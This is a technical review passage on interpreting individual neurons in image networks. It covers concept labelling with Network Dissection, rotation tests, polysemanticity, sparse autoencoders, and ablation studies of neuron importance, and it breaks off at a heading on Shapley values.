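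Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off neurons at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. An AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, another common technique, rescales each neuron's activations to keep their average and spread similar during training. It reduced the number of detectors considerably. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to mix concepts across neurons, but they did not test this. The networks had nearly the same accuracy (50.0% for the standard version, 49.2% without dropout and 50.5% with batch normalisation), so a network can perform about equally well with many or few neurons that match labelled concepts.

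### The rotation test

Before Network Dissection, there was some evidence that single neurons were nothing special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ for picture $x$, the activation along direction $v$ is

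$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_k v_k\, \phi_k(x)$$

A single neuron is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Szegedy and colleagues collected the pictures that produced the highest activation for single neurons and for combinations with random weights, in a small network for handwritten digits and in an AlexNet. In both cases, the pictures collected for a given neuron or combination seemed to share a theme, such as a particular pen stroke. The researchers concluded that the information about meaning lies in the layer as a whole, and that single neurons reveal no more about it than random combinations do.

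Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to beds with strength $b$ and one that responds to lamps with strength $l$. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two new units whose outputs are $(b+l)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(l-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The first new unit responds to both beds and lamps, and the second goes up for lamps and down for beds. No information is lost, because the reverse rotation recovers $b$ and $l$ exactly, but neither new unit responds only to beds or only to lamps.

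The team did the same with the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, using a random rotation $Q$ that made each new unit a random mixture of all 256 neurons. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' claim implied that the new units would match about as many concepts as the original neurons. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation.

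The rotation does not affect what the network can predict. If the later layers compute $g(r)$ from the original activations $r$, then computing $g(Q^T r')$ from the rotated activations $r' = Qr$ gives the same predictions, because $Q^T$ undoes the rotation. In their longer study, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and trained new fully connected layers on top. Accuracy on Places365 was 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it. They repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene-trained and an object-trained AlexNet, and both lost many detectors.

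Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because they judged directions by their top pictures, which can be misleading. In the longer study, one rotated unit's top pictures consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single neuron.

The test shows that the neuron axes are special in this layer, because a random rotation made concepts harder to find. One likely reason is that the network replaces negative values with zero separately for each neuron, which treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

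Comparing neurons with random mixtures of 256 neurons does not show that the neurons are the best directions, because random mixtures are a weak baseline and carefully chosen directions may do better than both. Klindt and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions between the neuron axes that were easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. The 80% figure also depends on the cut-off, since a unit whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 is excluded just like one that falls to zero. The test covers only the neurons' role, not their importance, which Zhou and colleagues studied in 2018 by removing single units from rotated layers.

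### Concepts that are spread over several neurons

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for better directions by learning them from labels. They used Broden and the same 0.5% threshold, but instead of choosing the best single neuron for a concept, they trained a weight $w_k$ for every neuron in the layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The term in brackets is 1 wherever neuron $k$ is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels above one half make up the predicted region. The team learned these weights for 682 outlined concepts. In a separate task, they trained weights for 1,189 concepts to predict whether each concept appeared anywhere in a picture. They tested both sets of weights on pictures not used in training.

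In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a weighted combination of neurons was at least as good as the best single neuron at outlining 76% of concepts and at detecting whether 88% were present. The exceptions were mainly concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which the weights were hard to learn. The average improvement was two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold for networks trained without them, so networks trained without labels seem to spread concepts over more neurons.

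A few neurons usually provide most of the gain. Performance at outlining concepts peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts and at 16 for objects, though colours needed 128. Detecting whether a concept was present took more neurons for most types of concept, and performance levelled off by about 50.

Fong and Vedaldi also showed that adding up the IoU over the whole collection hides a neuron's complete misses on some pictures behind its good results on others. When they calculated the IoU for each picture separately, the best single neuron for dogs scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation did not reach the threshold anywhere.

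These results are consistent with the rotation test, because single neurons can match concepts much better than random directions do and still match them less well than a combination of the right neurons. For 82% of the outlined concepts, neurons that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. A dog direction thus relies mostly on neurons that already respond to dogs. Fong and Vedaldi showed that the information can be read from the combinations they learned, but not that the network itself uses those combinations.

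Their paper also claims that neurons are shared between concepts. For each concept, they noted which neuron matched it best. In the first layer, about 15% of the neurons were the best match for at least 20 outlined concepts each, and in most layers many neurons were not the best match for any. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every concept has a best match, even if no neuron matches it well. With 682 concepts and 64 neurons in the first layer, each neuron there must be the best match for almost 11 concepts on average. A shared neuron can also have a single broader role. One neuron in the last convolutional layer matched sheep, horses and cows, and its masks covered the torso in all three.

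### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons seem to have no such broader role. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an algorithm to generate pictures that strongly activated neurons in the fully connected layers of an image network. Some of the pictures were hybrids, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, described in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Gabriel Goh and colleagues.

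A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be detecting a property they share, such as sleekness. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how to test this. A neuron for sleekness should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, so researchers can generate many different pictures that activate the neuron and check whether such things appear. When they did this for neurons of this kind, they found only cats and cars.

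Network Dissection can easily overlook neurons that respond to several concepts because it keeps only the best label. In the bed example, half of the neuron's masks lay outside beds. The IoU for beds would be 0.077 whether that half was scattered errors or all cars. In one of the Network Dissection paper's illustrations, a GoogLeNet neuron labelled as a plane detector responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label that names only one of a neuron's several concepts as too narrow. A measure that passes the missing-labels test should score such a label lower than the full description, but Network Dissection never scores descriptions such as "beds or cars".

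The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small artificial networks. For example, two neurons whose outputs can be negative can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane formed by the two neurons. When only the first feature is present, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along each of the other two gives −0.5, which the next layer can replace with zero. Each feature can therefore be read correctly as long as only one occurs at a time. If two occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three do, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present, as most objects are in a varied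 set of pictures.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In the rotated bed and lamp example, both new neurons respond to two things, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Finding a cat-and-car neuron therefore doesn't prove that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The evidence for superposition in real networks remains indirect, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis for large language models.

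Elhage and colleagues found that their artificial networks had both neurons with a single clear meaning and polysemantic ones. They note that real networks also have both kinds, often in the same layer. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. So neurons in the same layer differ in what they respond to and in whether a single description can cover it.

### Sparse autoencoders

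Fong and Vedaldi needed labels to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct the original activations from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

Here $e$ is the list of activations for a picture, $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction, $W_{enc}$, $W_{dec}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. In its basic form, training minimises

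$$\|e - \hat{e}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a new unit with its own direction in the layer. Allowing only a few units to be active at once is meant to make each one represent a single thing.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They gave each unit a monosemanticity score, which is high if the pictures that strongly activate it are similar, as measured by a second network. Even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its units scored higher than the original neurons. In a separate test, 71 participants were shown the top pictures of two units and asked which unit was more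 focused on one thing. Their answers matched the score 79% of the time.

Part of the gap between units and neurons comes from how the score is calculated. The score rescales each neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An autoencoder unit is at 0 for most pictures, so only the few that activate it count. The original neurons in this part of CLIP can be positive or negative, so an average picture falls near the middle of the scale and still counts. Their scores therefore largely reflect the low similarity between ordinary pictures. CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer, and the activations come from a part of it where nothing sets negative values to zero. There is less reason to expect special axes there than in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, so autoencoder units might not outscore AlexNet's neurons by as much.

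Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also found that the score barely differed between trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Results from other measures are inconclusive too. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders on three image networks and three picture collections. Nearly all of the autoencoders reconstructed at least 90% of the variation in the activations, but their monosemanticity scores never rose above 0.11. The team also had a language model describe what each unit responded to, then use the description to predict the unit's activation on other pictures. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with any of the standard measures.

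Klotz and colleagues used the approach of Network Dissection to compare autoencoder units with concepts that people had labelled, such as a striped belly in pictures of birds. They matched each concept to the best single unit and to a group of up to three units, and the groups consistently did better. An autoencoder can split one concept between units, for example with one for stripes and another for bellies. This is a milder form of the problem that Fong and Vedaldi found with neurons.

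They then used an image generator to edit pictures so that only one feature changed, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matching units switched on or off as they should. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. With one common type of trained autoencoder, adding units improved the match with the bird labels, but beyond a moderate size the units responded much less reliably to the edits. A simple classifier trained on the labels and given all of CLIP's activations matched the bird concepts far better than any of the autoencoders, so one unit, or even three, did not capture much of what the layer encoded about those concepts.

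## Experiments that remove neurons and measure the loss of accuracy

Labels and concept scores describe a neuron's role but don't measure its importance. The most direct way to measure importance is ablation, which means removing the neuron and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether neurons that strongly favour one class matter more than other neurons, and found almost no connection. Zhou and colleagues replied later that year that a connection does appear when one measures the loss of accuracy separately for each class.

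### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues examined a small fully connected network for the handwritten digits in MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They calculated each neuron's class selectivity, then silenced the neuron and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

Removing more selective neurons did not tend to do more damage than removing less selective ones. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and runs from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digit network, which is practically no relationship, and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where selective neurons tended to matter less. When the correlation was calculated separately for each layer, nearly all of the negative relationship came from the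 early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, too, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The selectivity index underrates neurons that carry a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class in general, and got similar results. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks by studying such neurons "may be misleading". They limited this warning to selectivity for classes because they had not measured selectivity for features.

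This result concerns what predicts a neuron's importance, and Morcos and colleagues note in an appendix that it does not show that all neurons are equally important. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of inequality within one layer. Its digit network had only 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and classified 94.6% of test pictures correctly. Removing one of these neurons lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. The more important neuron mattered for several classes, since without it the network failed on most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing a neuron that mattered almost exclusively for 1s lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. Large networks have no single neuron whose removal does this much damage, presumably because hundreds of others contribute to the classification.

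### Whether mixing layers hides a relationship

Testing whether neurons in the same layer differ in importance requires comparisons within that layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that such comparisons lead to different conclusions. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each to average out chance differences in training. They then removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least informative about the class, and compared the results with removal in random order.

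When neurons from all layers were ranked together, removing the least informative ones often reduced accuracy more than removing neurons at random, consistent with the results of Morcos and colleagues. Within a single layer, removing the most informative or most selective neurons generally reduced accuracy the most.

These results are an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Neurons in the first layer individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds on their outputs, so removing them substantially reduces accuracy. Neurons in the second layer carry more information, but many of them duplicate each other, so removing some reduces accuracy only a little. When the two layers are ranked together, the neurons that carry little information look important.

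This is a good explanation for the digit network but not for the convolutional ones, because Morcos and colleagues had already checked each layer of those separately and found no positive correlation. Batch normalisation may account for the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues report that the relationship was weak in their networks when they trained with it, although they tested no convolutional networks. Whether selectivity goes with overall importance within a layer therefore seems to depend on the network's architecture and training.

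### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on correctly labelled pictures. They then progressively removed neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training pictures, since a network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing it could apply to new ones. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer removals. The researchers had expected this because they reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to hold something the network needs.

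The pattern also held without shuffled labels. The team trained 200 networks of one design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the size of the training steps. The five networks that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy when neurons were removed than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, trained with a range of settings, the area under the curve of accuracy plotted against the number of neurons removed had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures.

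A neuron's importance therefore depends partly on the network around it. Two networks with the same design and training images can rely on their individual neurons to quite different degrees, even if people would label the neurons similarly.

### Damage to individual classes

Zhou and colleagues accepted that removing one neuron barely affects overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because a large loss in one class barely changes the average over 365 classes. Removing the bed neuron lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, and the large losses on youth hostels and bedrooms account for only about 0.1 of those points. The rest is the net effect of small losses and gains in other classes.

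In one study, researchers removed neurons one at a time from AlexNets and 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing any single neuron in the layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. But for more than half of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Removing a neuron often improved accuracy slightly on a few unrelated classes, which helps keep the overall drop small.

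Zhou and colleagues then looked at which neurons cause the largest maximum class accuracy drop, which is the drop in the class that loses the most accuracy when a neuron is removed. They plot accuracy drops as negative numbers, so a loss of 10 points appears as −10. The negative correlation between class selectivity and the maximum class drop therefore means that removing a more selective neuron tends to do more damage to the worst-hit class. The positive correlation with the overall drop means that removing it tends to do less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

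Barrett and colleagues, who include Morcos, replied that the correlation between selectivity and the maximum drop in class accuracy was statistically significant but weak, at about −0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. This is a fair objection to using selectivity as a guide to importance, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. But it doesn't cast doubt on the accuracy drops, so neurons in one layer can still matter for different classes even if the selectivity index poorly predicts which ones matter most.

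A cruder property, the L1 norm of a neuron (the sum of the absolute values of its weights), did better, correlating with both the overall drop and the maximum class drop. Engineers have long used this sum to decide which neurons to delete when they shrink a network.

The rule is less reliable for single weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked the individual weights of trained networks twice, once by size and once by the accuracy lost when they set each weight to zero. The largest 10% of weights included at most about 25% of the most important 10%. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so size is only weakly related to importance. Although Chen and colleagues call each weight a "neuron", their result concerns single weights and does not contradict the one for whole neurons, whose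 L1 norms each add up the sizes of hundreds or thousands of weights.

### Whether chance could produce the largest class drops

The maximum class drop is the largest of 365 noisy numbers for Places and of 1,000 for ImageNet, so it tends to be large even if the neuron has no special importance to any class. Removing any neuron shifts the scores slightly, which changes some borderline pictures from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In a class with few test pictures, several may go wrong together by chance.

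A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that removing a neuron turns 2.5% of pictures from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, regardless of class. The true drop is then zero everywhere, but in a class with $n$ test pictures the measured drop has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{n}}$$

ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so chance alone typically shifts a class's accuracy by 3.2 points, and the worst-hit of the 1,000 classes would typically lose about 11. For Places, Zhou and colleagues report 200 test pictures per class, which lowers the typical shift to 1.6 points and the worst-hit class's loss to about 5. Bau and colleagues report 100 pictures per class, in which case the worst-hit class would lose about 7.

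So removing a neuron with no special role could easily cause a drop of more than 10 points on ImageNet, but would seldom do so on Places. More than half of the neurons passed that mark on Places, which chance alone is unlikely to explain unless removing a neuron changes far more predictions than the 5% assumed here. A drop of 23 or 50 points is well beyond what chance would produce, but a drop of 11 or 12 points for one particular neuron is weak evidence that it has a special role.

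The classes that lost the most accuracy when a neuron was removed usually matched the pictures that activated it, which would be unlikely by chance. For example, removing a neuron activated by beds hurt accuracy on bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues tested this pattern with five copies of the scene-trained AlexNet. They trained a simple classifier on the neurons of three copies to predict the worst-hit class from how well a neuron matched each labelled concept. On the other two copies, it was right for 38.7% of the neurons, or 38.1% when its input was class selectivity instead. If the worst-hit class were random, with all 365 classes equally likely, the classifier would be right about 0.3% of the time. Some classes may be worst hit more often than others, which would make guessing easier, but probably not enough to explain these results.

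Chance can inflate a neuron's largest drop in accuracy for any one class, and a rotation control addresses this problem. Zhou and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer at random, as in the rotation test of Network Dissection, and removed one rotated direction at a time instead of one neuron. They took the maximum over the same classes and test pictures, so chance inflates the results for both. The largest drops were still clearly larger for neurons than for random directions.

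The comparison is also fair in how much activation it removes. If $a$ is the list of activations at one position in a picture and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the rotated directions, then

$$\sum_k \langle q_k, a\rangle^2 = \sum_k a_k^2$$

because a rotation does not change lengths. Averaged over the layer, removing a random direction takes away as much squared activation as removing a neuron does.

The control therefore supports the claim that neurons in this layer, taken together, specialise in certain classes more than random directions do. We cannot use it to determine how much of a single neuron's maximum drop is real. Chance could also still explain part of the difference, because removing neurons caused slightly larger overall drops than removing random directions, and a removal that changes more predictions will produce a larger maximum by chance. A stricter test would pick the worst-hit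 class on one set of pictures and measure its drop on another.

### Removing groups of neurons

In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. To choose neurons for each class, rather than a class for each neuron, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training pictures. They then removed groups of neurons and measured accuracy on pictures not used in the ranking, where removing neurons that had ranked high by luck would do little damage.

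They scored each class as a decision between that class and everything else, with equal weight on both sides, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes is the usual share of correct labels out of 365, for which guessing gives 0.27%. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Neurons removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
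| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four neurons most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important neurons, or 4% of the layer, brought the network's accuracy on ski resorts close to guessing but barely changed its overall accuracy. With only those 20 left, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes fairly well, but it could recognize almost no other type of scene.

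The drop in accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% is more severe than it seems. If the decision depends only on the network's top label, the network correctly rejects nearly every picture of something else, which gives it about 50% accuracy even if it recognises no ski resorts. The intact network would then have recognised about 63% of the ski resorts and the damaged one about 7%.

The pattern seen for ski resorts also appears in the averages over all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. This is the best evidence so far that neurons in one layer differ in importance for a given class, because the ranking and the test used different pictures.

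The sets of neurons chosen for different classes overlap. Choosing 20 neurons for each of 365 classes fills 7,300 places from a layer of 512, so the average neuron is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Removing the neurons chosen for ski resorts also affected other classes. It lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, which adds up to about 255 points of class accuracy over the 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so most of the loss must have come from other classes, perhaps other scenes with snow or mountains.

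Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar concentration in AlexNet. They removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

In vision transformers, as in VGG-16, removing a well-chosen group of units lowers accuracy far more than removing a random group of the same size. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identified circuits, groups of connected units that together represent a concept, in three vision transformers. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points on average, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units.

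### Whether interpretable neurons are the important ones

Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each neuron ranked among the four most important, and used intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well the neuron matched a labelled concept. Neurons important to many classes matched concepts better than neurons important to one class or none.

This result does not necessarily contradict Morcos and colleagues, who measured how selective a neuron is for one class rather than how well it detects a visual concept. A neuron that detects snow well has a high IoU for snow, but its class selectivity can be modest because it may be important for recognizing several classes, such as ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths.

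The conflict with the earlier AlexNet experiments is more real. Zhou and colleagues found that removing neurons that matched a concept well tended to cause smaller overall drops in accuracy, and that the match was only loosely related to the largest drop for any single class. Part of the explanation may be that Bau and colleagues counted how many classes each neuron ranked highly for, instead of how many points of accuracy were lost. A neuron can rank among the top four for ten classes even if removing it barely lowers accuracy on any of them, as long as removing any other neuron doesn't lower it more. The networks also differ, and neither study tried both measures on both networks. It is safer to say that interpretable neurons are often important to particular classes than that being interpretable makes a neuron important.

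Bau and colleagues went on to use their rankings to examine which neurons an adversarial attack changes most.

### What to put in place of the removed output

Removing a neuron means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer still needs a number as input. Researchers can use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that nothing guarantees zero is a neutral value for the network. Other options include the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) and its activation on a different, randomly chosen picture (resample ablation).

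Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of the information that the neuron carried about the picture. Spoofing is the insertion of false or contradictory information, which may lead the later layers to treat the picture as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion tells us how important the neuron was. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

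$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal prediction for input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is the prediction with the output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the damage from random replacements is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one.

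Li and Janson tested this on components of GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task where it had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as using its mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation there came from spoofing. The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked most important. The ranking by zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from a method that swaps only the names in the sentence, while the ranking by the best constant had a correlation of 0.91 with it.

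In a vision transformer, the measured loss of accuracy can depend heavily on what replaces the removed values. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. Some models have extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and hold intermediate results. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers throughout a model called DINOv3. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their average, with random noise of similar size or with the registers of other pictures left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%.

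Milder replacements can still reveal real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as when they replaced it with zero. The network needed that token's actual content, whereas the registers only had to contain register-like values.

When Morcos and colleagues removed many neurons from their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, replacing the neurons' outputs with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros, so they used zeros throughout. Amjad and colleagues, by contrast, found averages slightly less damaging in a few of their fully connected networks.

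These results are consistent if the effect of replacing a neuron's output depends on how ordinary the replacement value is. These neurons turn negative totals into zero, so many of them are at exactly zero for much of any picture. A small positive value at every position is more unusual. A register, by contrast, is never close to all zeros. Replacing outputs with zero is therefore less worrying in the AlexNet and VGG-16 experiments than in transformers. It could still exaggerate the importance of a neuron that is active on nearly every picture, because zero is unusual for that neuron.

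Resampling does not fully avoid the problem either, even though every value it uses is real. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with two neurons. Suppose that for pictures of one class, their activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around some centre. One picture lies at the right-hand edge of the disc and another at the top edge. Combining the first neuron's activation from one with the second neuron's activation from the other gives a point at a distance of

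$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

from the centre, which is outside the disc. Each value is normal, but the network never produces the combination.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal activations harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal pictures leave unused. In the pernicious case, the accuracy drop after ablation is partly due to pathways that play no role in ordinary predictions. None of the ablation studies of AlexNet or VGG-16 separated these cases.

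### Neurons that stand in for each other

Even with a perfect replacement value, removing one neuron at a time can miss important neurons that duplicate each other, as two lamp neurons might.

Meyes and colleagues found partial duplication of this kind in their small digit network. For some pairs of neurons, removing both reduced accuracy by more than the two separate removals combined. With one pair, the network classified more than half of the 6s correctly after losing either neuron alone but misclassified those same 6s after losing both.

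Amjad and colleagues observed redundancy on a larger scale in the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which had 500 neurons. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network lost its ability to classify pictures, even though 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. In the layer before, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active, and these were sufficient for the network to work and necessary to keep it from failing.

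*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports an experiment on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Researchers identified five neurons whose activations helped to predict whether an answer would be right. Removing any one of them changed nothing, but removing all five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while removing five random neurons had no effect. The finding is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 200 items and the drop amounts to four answers.

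Training can encourage such duplication. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by storing the same information in several neurons, though only in as many as necessary. As expected, their networks trained with dropout tolerated the removal of neurons up to about the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

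Dropout can also spread class information across a layer, so that individual neurons matter less even though the layer as a whole remains as important. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and measured the most that removing each neuron reduced accuracy on any one class. These maximum drops became much smaller in that layer and larger in the layer before it, while the network's overall accuracy at recognising scenes fell by only 2 points.

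The opposite problem occurs when neurons matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that can each be on or off. The picture belongs to class A if exactly one of them is on and to class B otherwise. Knowing the state of only one neuron doesn't help determine the class, so both neurons score zero on measures such as mutual information or selectivity. Ablation handles this case better than selectivity does, because removing either neuron would make the class impossible to determine.

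A small accuracy drop after removing a single neuron is poor evidence that the neuron is unimportant, because another neuron may have compensated for its loss. A large drop is better evidence of importance, provided that the value substituted for the neuron's output is one it ordinarily produces. Removing neurons in groups helps reveal this compensation, but a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so researchers cannot test them all. Shapley values instead average a neuron's effect over many different groups.

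### Dependence that training has built in

A different objection, from *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), is that ablating a neuron shows what the finished network relies on, not what any network needs to do the task, because the network developed around that neuron. A network that never had a bed neuron might recognise bedrooms just as well by other means. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed neurons' selectivity during training instead of removing neurons afterwards.

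Neurons can be important to a trained network even though it could learn to do without them. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from each of the two most sensitive layers of a VGG-19, one layer at a time. The share of pictures whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell sharply, though the size of the drop varied between runs by up to 30 percentage points. After one more pass through the training pictures, the share was within a point of its original value. Even with about 80% of a layer removed, the network recovered to within 4 points.

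When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10% of a network's individual weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level. Almost all of this lasting loss came from removing weights in a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

A neuron's importance can also change during training. Ranadive (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, reports that class-selective neurons appear within the first few passes through the training images and then become much less common. Removing single neurons at that early stage showed that the network depended on the selective ones. Morcos and colleagues had tested fully trained networks, where the remaining selective neurons may be left over from a stage when they mattered more.

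## Scores that divide credit for a prediction among neurons

Removing neurons one at a time understates their importance when they can substitute for each other. Suppose a network's accuracy is 90% with neuron A, neuron B or both, and 10% with neither. Removing either neuron alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so single-neuron ablation gives each a score of zero, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points.

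The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a reward among the players of a cooperative game, handles this case better. It starts with neither neuron and averages how much accuracy each one adds over all the orders in which they can be added. The first neuron added raises accuracy from 10% to 90%, and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 40 percentage points, and the two scores sum to the 80 points that the pair adds.

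### Shapley values for thousands of neurons

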